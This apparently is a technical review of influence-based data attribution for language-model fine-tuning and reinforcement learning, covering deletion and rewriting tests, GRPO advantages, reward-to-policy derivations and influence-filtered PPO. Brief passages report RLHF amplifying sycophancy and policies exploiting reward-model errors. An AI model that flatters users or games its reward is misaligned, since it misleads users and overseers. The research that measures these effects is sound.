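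| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scored rewritten | Lowest-scored rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Replacing the responses with statements of compliance lowered the rate, and the effect of both kinds of rewriting grew with the number of examples. The same test on OLMo2-7B used refusals of harmful requests. With the original data, the model's safety score on the HarmBench benchmark was 84%. Deleting the highest-scored examples should weaken refusal and deleting the lowest-scored ones should strengthen it, but both gave 82.5%. Rewriting the highest-scored examples to comply lowered the score to 42%, compared with 63% for rewriting random ones.

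This shows that the scores identify examples that matter for the behavior, but it does not confirm the scores' predictions, because an influence score estimates the effect of an example as written and a new response has a new gradient. Rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking, and selecting by the absolute value of the score worked about as well as using its sign. So a large score of either sign marks a prompt where a different response would change the behavior. The sign is supposed to separate examples that strengthen the behavior from those that weaken it, but the deletion tests give little evidence that it does.

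The weak effect of deletion doesn't refute the estimator either. Deleting 2.5% of the data may have a true effect of a point or less. The reported shares suggest a test set of about 610 unanswerable questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so even a correct prediction of such a small change would look like noise. Luo and colleagues report the direction of the effects but not how large a change the scores had predicted. Comparing the predicted and measured changes would be a fairer test of the estimator.

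On OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing which examples to rewrite, including TRAK, the gradient dot product and a probe for unanswerable questions. The influence function beat the probe, reversing their order in the deletion tests. They offer a plausible reason. A probe picks out examples whose text already shows the behavior. These are the right ones to delete, but many already decline to answer, so rewriting them to decline changes little. The influence function also finds prompts where declining would have been appropriate but the original response gave an answer.

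A ranking computed with one model may also be useful for another. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting examples selected using OLMo2-1B generally had much larger effects on the three other models than rewriting random examples. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-scored examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. But Zhang and colleagues stress that a preference pair can help one model and harm another. Both can be right, because the set of prompts that affect a behavior may be more consistent across models than the exact value of a preference pair.

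### Why the results differ

The effect of removing examples depends on whether enough of the cause remains to produce the behavior, not just on how many examples are removed. Goodfire removed 8% of the pairs and cut harmful compliance by more than half, while Blank and colleagues removed 23% and changed almost nothing. In Rosser and Lee's main experiment, which fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, removing 10% or 25% was mostly no better than random removal, whichever method did the ranking.

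Deleting a training example removes only that example's effect on the model, and other examples may have the same effect. Rewriting the example, or swapping the labels of a preference pair, also trains the model in the opposite direction. Swaps are therefore useful for developers but harder to interpret as tests of influence scores, because swapping enough pairs can suppress a behavior that those pairs did not originally cause.

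Whether filtering changes a behavior seems to depend mostly on how concentrated its cause is in the training data. In Rosser and Lee's main experiment, targeted filtering clearly reduced only one of seven behaviors, refusal. The others included bold type and the phrase "your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", but removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model use the phrase less. Stripping every bold marker from the training data did not reduce its use of bold type. Training on coding problems alone brought out every behavior except refusal, though some only weakly. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant's manner before this stage and that almost any examples of an assistant at work would bring it out. If so, ranking the fine-tuning data cannot find the cause, which lies in an earlier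 stage of training.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), which describes an activation-based tool that the company sells, found a similar divide within the preference dataset used for OLMo 3. The researchers altered some responses to mention goblins, and after DPO the model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated prompts. The tool located the altered data and removed the habit. It also restored refusals that DPO had weakened. But it only partly reduced the model's learned habit of making up web links, and it could not fully remove a tendency to praise users for nonsensical physics questions. Each of these last two behaviours had been linked to an identifiable cluster of pairs, so finding the relevant pairs was not always enough to undo their effect.

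Harmful compliance and the planted habits are easy cases for any method because a single pair shows the behavior openly, with one response that has it and one that doesn't. A reader could sort such pairs by hand. Gradient scores would be most useful where no single pair looks suspicious, as with sycophancy in OLMo 3, but Blank and colleagues did not test them there. The clearest test would be to train one model on the 25,000 pairs with the highest gradient scores and another on 25,000 random pairs, since at that size a better selection could still make a visible difference.

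## What counts as a training example when the model generates its own data?

In the experiments so far, the training examples existed before training began, so researchers could delete some of them and retrain. In reinforcement learning, the model generates data during training, so before researchers compute an influence score, they have to decide what to remove and what happens to later rollouts.

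### Six units

The smallest possible training example is a single decision. Hu and colleagues, who worked mainly with simulated games, vehicles and robots, score records that each contain a state, the action taken, its log-probability at the time, the reward, the estimated value of the state, and the advantage. In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Removing a record deletes one term from the loss, but the token stays in the text and the later tokens still depend on it. The score therefore estimates the effect of reinforcing that token, not the effect of writing a different one.

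For language models, Hu and colleagues switch to treating the whole rollout as the training example. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) does the same for models trained to reason with PPO. The method stores each rollout's prompt, response and reward, along with the value estimate and advantage at every token, and discards rollouts with negative scores before the model trains on them. Rollouts are convenient for explaining behavior because people can read them, but this requires saving the text. Nautiyal's training logs held only hashes, short codes that identify a text without preserving it, so Nautiyal had to study individual rollouts using new responses from a saved checkpoint. Saving only one gradient per training step is also insufficient, because every rollout in that step then gets the same score.

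PPO can train on the same rollout several times within a round. Liu and colleagues score each use in a minibatch separately, which shows when in training a rollout mattered. But the uses can substitute for one another. Suppose the first use raises a token's probability by 20%, so that clipping removes the token from the second use. If we delete the first use, the second is no longer clipped and produces much of the same increase. Each use may then have a small leave-one-out effect even if the whole rollout has a large one, as with duplicate examples in ordinary training.

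Developers who train on problems with checkable answers choose only the prompts, so there is no fixed response to look for when testing whether they trained on someone's private problems. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the model's success rate and responses on each prompt before and after training. This separated training prompts from others with an AUC of around 0.8, but worked less well on prompts the model could already solve. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) defines an influence score for prompts. Removing a prompt removes every group of responses the model would have generated for it, whereas removing one group skips the prompt in one round only. The same prompt can matter a great deal in round 2, when the model solves it a quarter of the time, and not at all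 in round 20, when it always succeeds.

If a reward model supplies the rewards, the preference pairs behind it are training examples too. The table compares the six units.

| Unit | What removing it means | What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token or state-action record | Drop one term from the loss and keep the text | Context, action, old log-probability, advantage | Which step in a response changed the model? |
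| One use in a minibatch | Skip the sample in one update and keep its other uses | The order of the minibatches and the parameters at each update | When did the sample matter? |
| Rollout | Drop all its terms from the round | Full text, old log-probabilities, advantages, and in GRPO the group's rewards | Which response taught the behavior? |
| GRPO group | Skip one prompt in one round | Every rollout in the group and its reward | Which set of attempts taught the behavior? |
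| Prompt | Never generate responses to it | The prompt, the checker and checkpoints that can generate new responses | Which problems belong in the training set? |
| Preference pair | Retrain the reward model without it, then repeat reinforcement learning | The preference data, the reward model, and the prompts and starting model for reinforcement learning | Which human judgment led to the behavior? |

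### Replaying later rounds or running them again

A rollout has an optimization effect, which comes through the parameter updates, and a sampling effect, which arises because the updated model generates different rollouts in later rounds. Removing the rollout and replaying the rest of training on the recorded data measures the optimization effect alone. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* defines its leave-one-out effect this way. Liu and colleagues instead let the model trained without the rollout generate new rollouts in later rounds, so their definition includes both effects.

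Suppose a model with one parameter $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. It gives one answer in each round. A correct answer has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one has 0, so only correct answers cause an update. With a learning rate of 1, a correct answer adds $1-\sigma(\theta)$ to $\theta$. The parameter starts at $\theta=0$. The model answers correctly in the first round, which raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and the chance of a correct answer in the second round from 50% to 62%. The table shows $\theta$ after the second round.

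| Second round | With the first answer | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay a correct answer | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Replay a wrong answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sample a new answer (average) | 0.735 | 0.25 | 0.485 |

The effect of the first answer is 0.424 under replay, averaged over the second answers that the original model would give, and 0.485 when the second answer is sampled anew. The difference of 0.061 is the sampling effect. It arises because the first answer made a correct second answer 12 percentage points more likely, and a correct second answer would have added 0.5 to $\theta$.

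The sampling effect is an eighth of the total here, but that proportion need not hold elsewhere. It should be largest for a rollout that contains something rare, such as the first successful use of a new method. The immediate change in the parameters may be small, but the model then tries the method more often and can learn from each new attempt. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring records only within the round that uses them, where the data are already fixed. *BXRL* (2026) points out that such scores omit the benefit of an update that leads the model to collect better data later.

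Sampling new responses is also noisier than replay. In the example, a single new run without the first answer ends at either 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, so measuring a difference of 0.485 requires averaging over many runs. In a real round with thousands of rollouts, the effect of one rollout is far smaller relative to this noise. Replay avoids the noise by reusing stored data, but it trains the altered model on responses that the model might not have generated. This hardly matters when only one rollout is removed, but it matters more for a developer who wants to filter out a tenth of the data in every round, because the filtered model will generate its own later data.

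### Rollouts in a group are not separate examples

Hu and colleagues expect their method to extend to GRPO as long as each sample has a well-defined gradient. But in GRPO, each rollout's advantage depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in its group, as in the earlier group with one correct answer and three wrong ones.

| Rollouts in the group | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
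|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Without one wrong answer | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Without the correct answer | – | 0 |

Without the correct answer, the three wrong answers all have the same reward, so the group has no gradient, assuming there is no distance penalty. Groups with equal rewards are common enough that DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, filters out prompts on which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails.

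A gradient dot product normally uses the recorded advantages, as if the other rollouts would have kept theirs. To see how much this matters, let $h_i$ be the gradient of rollout $i$'s average log-probability per token, with the correct answer first. If the model makes a single update per batch, the group moves the parameters in the direction

$$G=\tfrac14\big(1.73\,h_1-0.58\,h_2-0.58\,h_3-0.58\,h_4\big)=0.433\,h_1-0.144\,(h_2+h_3+h_4).$$

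With fixed advantages, removing the last wrong answer just deletes $-0.144\,h_4$. With recomputed advantages, the direction becomes

$$G_{-4}=\tfrac13\big(1.41\,h_1-0.71\,h_2-0.71\,h_3\big)=0.471\,h_1-0.236\,(h_2+h_3).$$

The push away from each of the other wrong answers grows by 63%. Removing the correct answer makes an even larger difference. If the advantages stay fixed, the three remaining terms push the model away from its wrong answers, an update GRPO could never produce from those three rollouts. If the advantages are recomputed, the entire update disappears, so the correct answer's leave-one-out effect is all of $G$.

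Suppose we remove each wrong answer in turn, recompute the advantages, subtract the new update from the original, and add up the three differences. The sign of the total depends on how we average. If we average over the three remaining rollouts, as above, the total is $-0.27\,G$, and the wrong answers seem to have weakened the update. If we keep dividing by the original four, the total is $+0.55\,G$, and they seem to have strengthened it. Holding the advantages fixed avoids this ambiguity because the four contributions add up to exactly $G$. This is a sensible way to divide up an update that happened, but it does not predict the result of filtering out a rollout before the advantages are computed.

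One could also replace the deleted rollout with a newly sampled one. If the model solves this problem a quarter of the time, the replacement for the correct answer will be wrong three times in four, and the group will then have no effect on training. Comparing training with the original and the replacement measures how much the model gained from happening to sample that correct answer.

In GRPO, the smallest unit we can remove without changing the other terms is the whole group, unless the implementation also normalizes across the batch. Rollouts depend on one another less in PPO, because they affect one another's advantages only through the network that estimates the expected reward, which learns from all of them.

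### From a preference pair to the policy

Min and colleagues define a preference pair's influence as its effect on the reward model's validation loss, and Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used the reward model's loss as a stand-in for PPO. Neither calculation measures influence on the policy itself, but under an idealized assumption about reinforcement learning, getting from the reward model to the policy takes only a short further step.

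Assume that training reaches the optimal policy on which the DPO loss is based. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives its formula with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. For one prompt, we maximize

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

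$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Now change the reward from $r$ to $r+\epsilon\delta$, where $\delta(y)$ is the change for response $y$. The new optimum multiplies each old probability by $e^{\epsilon\delta(y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that they add up to 1. At $\epsilon=0$, the derivative of $\log\pi(y)$ is therefore $(\delta(y)-\mathbb{E}[\delta])/\beta$. If $\ell(y)$ is the length of a response, the average length changes at the rate

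$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{d\epsilon}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\,(\delta-\mathbb{E}[\delta])\big]=\frac{\text{Cov}(\ell,\delta)}{\beta}.$$

The covariance is over responses from the current optimal policy. Raising the reward of every response by the same amount has no effect.

Suppose the policy gives two answers equally often, one of 100 tokens and one of 300, and the reward for the long one rises by 0.01. The covariance between length and the change in reward is $0.5\times300\times0.01-200\times0.005=0.5$. Dividing by $\beta=0.1$ gives an estimated rise of 5 tokens in average length. The exact result is almost the same. The odds of the long answer rise by a factor of $e^{0.1}=1.105$, which brings the average to 205.0 tokens.

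For a preference pair $d$, the influence function from the reward-model stage gives the change in reward for any response:

$$\delta_d(x,y)\approx\frac{\omega}{n}\,\nabla r(x,y)^\top H^{-1}(g_w-g_l).$$

Substituting this into the covariance gives the pair's influence on the policy's average length:

$$I(d;\ell)\approx\frac{\omega}{n\beta}\;c^\top H^{-1}(g_w-g_l),\qquad c=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_y\big(\ell(y),\nabla r(x,y)\big)\big].$$

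This has the same form as the score of Min and colleagues, except that $c$ replaces the gradient from the validation pairs. One can estimate $c$ by sampling several responses to each prompt from the trained policy and computing the reward model's gradient on each. This avoids the need for a validation set of short answers, which might not represent what the chatbot does. Any other measurable behavior, such as agreement with the user, can replace length.

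Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same covariance to analyze a whole reward function. They find that its effect on a yes-or-no behavior is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the base model shows the behavior, so the reward can hardly change a behavior that is almost always or almost never present. A first-order score can have the wrong sign under strong optimization because, as they warn, a few rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

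### How far a small bias can grow

The toy reward model for length, in which annotators chose the longer response 57% of the time, shows how much the second stage can add. Its preference for the longer answer is 0.284. If the reference model gives the short and long answers equally often and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the long answer 57% of the time, matching the annotators. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds are raised to the tenth power and the policy gives the long answer 94% of the time. Removing a hundred of the pairs that favor length then shortens the average answer by only about 1.3 tokens, because the policy already gives the long answer so often. If the two answers were equally common, removing those pairs would shorten it by about 6 tokens. A pair's influence on the policy therefore depends on the current policy as well as on the reward model.

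*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar calculation for annotators whose judgment shifts under stress. If they prefer one response 53% of the time instead of 50%, the reward gap grows by 0.12. With $\beta=0.1$, that would raise the model's chance of choosing that response over the other from 50% to 77%. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the effect in real systems.

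Actual training can fall well short of this optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the policy gradient almost vanishes when a reward model gives similar scores to all of a prompt's likely responses. The policy may then barely move in the time available. The derivation also assumes that the policy can change its responses to each prompt independently, but a real network shares its parameters across prompts. In recipes without a distance penalty, $\beta=0$, the formula gives no finite answer, and the result depends on when training stops.

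### What experiments have measured

No published study appears to trace a single preference pair through both stages and check the result by retraining the reward model and then the policy. *PARL* (2023) accounts for how the optimal policy changes with the reward's parameters during training, but it does this to improve the reward, not to trace behavior back to pairs. Shapira and colleagues found that differences in learned reward predicted whether sycophancy increased or decreased, which supports the second stage, from reward to policy.

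The closest measurement of the full path from preference data to trained policy is for whole datasets. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, altered the preference data, retrained the reward model, and reran PPO on Llama-7B. They balanced the data so that, for each difference in length, the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter. Separately, they added pairs in which the rejected response answers a different prompt. They used technical questions from Stack Exchange, general questions from WebGPT, and synthetic dialogues from RLCD.

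| Data | Change to the preference pairs | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | None | 0.55 | 257 |
| Stack Exchange | Balanced | −0.09 | 148 |
| Stack Exchange | Mismatched pairs added | 0.37 | 256 |
| WebGPT | None | 0.72 | 230 |
| WebGPT | Mismatched pairs added | 0.35 | 139 |
| RLCD | None | 0.67 | 94 |
| RLCD | Balanced | 0.62 | 82 |
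| RLCD | Mismatched pairs added | 0.43 | 112 |

Changing the preference data can change the policy. Balancing the Stack Exchange pairs shortened the average answer by 109 tokens, to well below the pre-PPO average of 203. Simulated judges preferred these answers to those from standard PPO 57% of the time.

But the reward model's bias poorly predicted the size of the change in answer length, and sometimes its direction. On Stack Exchange, adding mismatched pairs lowered the correlation by a third but left the length almost unchanged, perhaps because answers there were already close to the length limit. On RLCD, adding mismatched pairs also lowered the correlation, but the answers became longer. A correlation also ignores the size of differences in reward, while the policy's response depends on the covariance. These results cast doubt on whether a score based on the reward model's validation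 loss can rank pairs by their effect on the chatbot.

### When rollouts train the reward model

Some developers retrain the reward model during reinforcement learning, using comparisons of the current policy's responses. A rollout can then become half of a preference pair and change the rewards of later rollouts, in addition to its direct effect on the policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive the size of this indirect effect. For a response $y$ compared with a reference response $y'$, it is

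$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\,\bar g_r^\top\,I_{\text{BT}}(x,y,y')\,\big],$$

where $I_{\text{BT}}$ is the influence of the comparison on the reward model's parameters and $\bar g_r$ is the reward's average gradient over the policy's responses. The term is positive when training the reward model on the comparison would raise the policy's future rewards. Standard training leaves it out. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy then exploits the reward model's errors, and that retraining on the resulting responses can reinforce those errors.

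One experiment tested a correction on Llama-3.2-1B. In each of 500 iterations, the model wrote eight responses and trained on the one with the highest reward, either with or without an approximation of the missing term. On 817 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, a judge model preferred the corrected model's answer 440 times and the standard model's 256 times, with the rest tied. That version of the correction uses the simulated human's preferences to pick a response, which could explain the gain. A version that estimates the term from changes in the reward model alone won 242 times and lost 201 times. This is modest evidence that the indirect effect matters, and the experiment used a reward model in which only the final layer could change.

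## How is a rollout's influence computed within one round of training?

Hu and colleagues limit attribution to a single round because the data collected for that round, called the rollout buffer, stay fixed while the model trains on them. Their scores estimate how much each item in the buffer contributed to the change from $\theta_k$, the parameters at the start of round $k$, to $\theta_{k+1}$. They warn that errors might compound exponentially if the scores covered many rounds and ignored how the data change.

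### Targets for an action, for return and for a whole response

In games and robotics, the unit is one state-action record. To explain a particular choice, such as why a simulated car slows down behind another, the target function is the log-probability of that action $a$ in that state $s$:

$$f_{\text{action}}(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

To find the records that helped the model earn more reward, we need a target for the return. The expected return itself, $J(\theta)$, is awkward to use, because it has no fixed validation set and the returns of single runs vary so much that the scores would be noisy. Hu and colleagues replace it with a surrogate:

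$$f_{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big].$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of the round, and $\hat A_{\text{ref}}$ is its estimated advantage. This policy generated the round's buffer, so the buffer also serves as the validation set, without extra sampling.

The surrogate is meant to match the gradient of the expected return, not its value. If the advantages are exact, the surrogate's gradient at $\theta_k$ points in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. Far from $\theta_k$, changes in the surrogate are a poor measure of changes in the return. For example, reducing the probability of one bad action to zero makes $f_{\text{return}}$ infinite, even if the return barely changes.

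For language models, the unit is a prompt $x$ with its whole response $y$, and the target becomes

$$f_{\text{seq}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\hat A_{\text{last}}(x,y)\big],$$

where $\hat A_{\text{last}}$ is the advantage at the last token. The reward model scores only the finished response, while the distance penalty applies at every token. Using the last token's advantage gives more weight to the reward model's score. The choice mattered in practice: when filtering used $f_{\text{return}}$ on a language model, training improved faster than ordinary PPO at first but ended at the same level.

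### The score

The influence score is a TracIn sum over the round's updates. With $\theta_j$ for the parameters before update $j$ and $z_i$ for record $i$,

$$I_i=\sum_{j:\,z_i\text{ in batch }j}\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta_j,z_i).$$

Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the objective that PPO maximizes, so there is no minus sign. The control experiments used buffers of 2,048 records, batches of 64 and ten passes through the data, which makes 320 updates per round. Each record's sum therefore has ten terms, one per pass.

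At the round's first update, the formula becomes much simpler. The policy has not changed yet, so PPO's probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The policy gradient from record $i$ is $u_i=\hat A_i\,h_i$, where $h_i=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$. The gradient of $f_{\text{return}}$ is the average of these same vectors over the buffer. The score is therefore

$$I_i=u_i\cdot\bar u,\qquad \bar u=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n u_j.$$

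A record scores well for return if its own push on the policy agrees with the average push of the whole buffer.

*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same formula without a target function. The method assumes that most gradients in a minibatch point in a useful direction, and it drops any training example whose gradient opposes the average. The paper applies this rule to PPO, GRPO and DPO.

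### Harmful records have wrong advantages

Hu and colleagues looked at the records with the most negative scores for return. In FrozenLake, a grid game where the player must reach a goal without falling into holes, these were often bad moves with a positive advantage or good moves with a negative one. In MiniGrid, another navigation task, the agent moved away from the goal and still received a positive advantage.

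To check this, they estimated the true advantage in FrozenLake by averaging the results of many runs through the same state and action. Among the lowest-scored records, the advantage used in training often had the opposite sign from this estimate, and the gap between the two was large.

The simplified formula explains most of this. A record's score is $\hat A_i$ multiplied by $h_i\cdot\bar u$. The second factor is positive when the buffer as a whole makes the action more likely. The score is negative exactly when the two factors have opposite signs. A negative score therefore marks a record that pushes the action's probability in the opposite direction from the rest of the buffer, and its advantage is wrong as long as the rest of the buffer is right.

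If wrong advantages are the problem, one could drop the records whose advantage conflicts with the average for the same state, without computing gradients. In FrozenLake, this worked almost as well as filtering by influence. In MiniGrid, it did worse than ordinary PPO, probably because the model seldom visits the same state twice, so the averages are noisy. Gradients also make it possible to compare records from different states, if the network treats those states alike.

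### How a behavior forms

Hu and colleagues used the action target to track how records contributed to an agent slowing down when close behind another car in a driving simulator. The records that contributed most changed during training.

1. Early in training, only the action and its advantage mattered. The top records showed the car slowing down with a positive advantage, or doing something else with a negative one, in all kinds of traffic.
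2. Later, the top records came mostly from similar situations, in which the car was also following another.
3. Near convergence, most scores were close to zero and the top records showed little pattern.

They measured the second change with roughness, the average squared difference between two records' scores, weighted toward pairs from similar states. Roughness was high at first and then dropped sharply, which means similar states had developed similar scores. The same happened in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. Roughness stayed low in the last phase, so the evidence for a separate third phase is that the scores shrank.

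The output layer of a network suggests why the phases come in this order. Let $\phi(s)$ be the activations that feed into this layer, $\pi(s)$ the list of action probabilities, and $e_a$ a list with 1 for action $a$ and 0 elsewhere. The output layer's part of the dot product between the target and record $i$ is

$$\big[(e_a-\pi(s))\cdot(e_{a_i}-\pi(s_i))\big]\times\big[\phi(s)\cdot\phi(s_i)\big].$$

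The first factor compares the actions and the second compares the states. An untrained network gives most states similar activations, so the scores depend mostly on the first factor. With five equally likely actions, this factor is 0.8 if the record and the target have the same action and −0.2 otherwise. Multiplying it by the advantage gives the pattern of the first phase. As the network learns to distinguish traffic situations, the second factor begins to identify similar states. Once the policy takes action $a$ 99% of the time, $e_a-\pi(s)$ is nearly zero, and so are the scores.

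### Iterative influence-based filtering

Hu and colleagues first tested the scores in single rounds. They removed the records with negative scores for return, retrained from the same starting parameters, and compared the resulting policy with the one trained on all the records. Filtering mostly improved the return, while removing a similar number of random records mostly lowered it.

Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) repeats this in every round:

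1. The current policy fills a buffer with new data.
2. The algorithm computes the gradient of the target function on this buffer, using only the parameters at the start of the round.
3. It scores every record by the dot product of this gradient with the record's own gradient.
4. It drops a share $p$ of the records with negative scores, starting from the lowest.
5. PPO trains on the remaining records, and the improved policy fills the next buffer.

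Using one set of parameters instead of all 320 avoids a second training pass. The dot products can also be computed without storing a gradient for each record. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of two short vectors, the layer's input and the error at its output, so the dot product of two examples' gradients is the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their errors. Scoring took at most 0.25 seconds per round, compared with 1.4 to 4.5 seconds for the updates.

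Across six control and navigation tasks, IIF needed 20–67% fewer rounds than PPO to reach the same performance. It reached PPO's best result in 29–72% less time. Random filtering did worse than no filtering, so the gain doesn't come just from using less data.

These figures come from three runs per task, using the best of several values of $p$ for each task. A later comparison by Liu and colleagues, several of whom also developed IIF, was less favorable. They tested IIF on six tasks with a version of PPO that uses a distance penalty instead of clipping. IIF needed 14–47% less data than PPO, but took 10% and 33% longer on two of the tasks.

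The language-model experiment trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model from 2021, to write less toxic text. In each of 109 rounds, the model wrote 30-token continuations of 256 prompts, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. IIF dropped about half of the rollouts in each round.

| | Standard PPO | IIF |
|---|---|---|
| Updates, seconds per round | 85.6 | 40.4 |
| Influence scores, seconds per round | – | 2.2 |
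| Total, seconds per round | 88.2 | 45.3 |
| Rounds to converge, relative to PPO | 100% | 49% |
| Total runtime to converge, relative to PPO | 100% | 25% |

Training was four times as fast with IIF because each round took about half as long and about half as many rounds were needed. IIF also ended with a higher reward. The evidence from the separate toxicity test is less secure, because the test prompts are in English but the classifier appears from its name to be a Danish model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the task with their version of PPO, their method was more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. If the exact figures are below four and three, IIF was less than twice as fast as standard training.

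### Can a noisy buffer judge itself?

The target function uses the same advantage estimates that the filter is supposed to correct. In supervised learning, the validation set is usually clean and separate from the training data, but here the round's own noisy data serve as both the training set and the validation set.

Hu and colleagues reply that errors in single records mostly cancel in the average. The target closely resembles PPO's objective, so if PPO improves the policy on this buffer, the buffer's average gradient must be fairly reliable. In their conference slides, they describe filtering as purifying the learning signal and amplifying PPO's gains. They also report a failure in one round of the driving task, where both PPO and filtering made the policy worse.

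Under the simplified score, the buffer's total influence on the target is $\sum_i u_i\cdot\bar u=n\|\bar u\|^2$. Dropping records with $u_i\cdot\bar u<0$ removes only negative terms, so the total can only grow. To first order, then, filtering always strengthens the update in the buffer's existing direction. This helps if that direction is right, but it can't reverse a wrong one.

Suppose five records contain the same action in the same state, with $\|h\|=1$. Their estimated advantages are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −2, so the average is 0.4. The first four records each score 0.4 and the last scores −0.8, so the filter drops the last one. If the action is actually good, this removes an error. But if the network that estimates the advantages overrates this state's outcome in most records, the filter drops the only correct one, because averaging removes independent errors but not shared ones.

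A single extreme error can also pass the filter. If the last advantage is −5 instead, the average becomes −0.2. The extreme record then scores +1 and the other four score −0.2 each, so the filter keeps the error and drops the rest. Jia and colleagues call this self-protection. It happens because the average includes each example's own gradient, which adds $\|u_i\|^2/n$ to that example's score. They instead compare each example with the average of the others, which worked better in most of their experiments.

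In a buffer of 2,048 records, each record's own gradient has little weight in the average, but it may still matter to the score of a record from an unusual state. If that record's gradient is nearly perpendicular to all the others, its score comes only from its own contribution to the average, so the score is positive however wrong the record's advantage is.

Because filtering amplifies an existing direction, larger steps might also produce part of the gain. Hu and colleagues report comparisons with random filtering and advantage-based filters, but not with PPO at a higher learning rate.

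### Why removing every negative record is often worse

If the first-order scores were exact, dropping every record with a negative score would be best, since each removal would add to the gain. The table shows the average reduction in training rounds relative to PPO when the filter drops different shares of these records.

| Share dropped | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
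| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

Dropping everything was clearly worse only in LunarLander, a simulated moon landing. It did little harm in FrozenLake and Acrobot, and in MiniGrid it gave the fastest progress by this measure. Hu and colleagues also report that it made training less stable and lowered final performance, and they recommend dropping less in complex tasks.

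Their explanation is that influence is not additive, meaning that the effect of removing a set of records differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024), by some of the same researchers, found that in supervised learning, picking the examples with the highest individual scores can fail, and that adaptive selection, which accounts for interactions between examples, gives better results.

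The five records above, with advantages of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −5, show how this happens. Each record's score is its advantage multiplied by the average advantage of the others. The extreme record scores −5, but the other four also score −0.5 each because their averages include it. Dropping every record with a negative score would leave nothing to train on. Dropping only the worst one and rescoring gives the remaining four a score of +1 each. A gentle filter similarly removes the worst records and leaves the doubtful ones for PPO.

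Scores near zero are also the least reliable, because they come from the start of the round and their sign may change during the 320 updates that follow.

### Influence-Guided PPO

Shu and colleagues apply local scores to models that reason step by step, and they avoid the circularity by using a separate validation set. Their method, Influence-Guided PPO (I-PPO), takes worked solutions $y^*$ that people wrote or approved. In each round it computes the average gradient of the ordinary supervised loss on them:

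$$\bar g_{\text{val}}=\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x^*,y^*)}-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x^*).$$

A rollout's score is the dot product of this gradient with the gradient of its PPO loss. I-PPO drops every rollout with a negative score and weights each remaining one by its score divided by the average score. It uses PPO because GRPO computes each rollout's advantage relative to the rest of its group.

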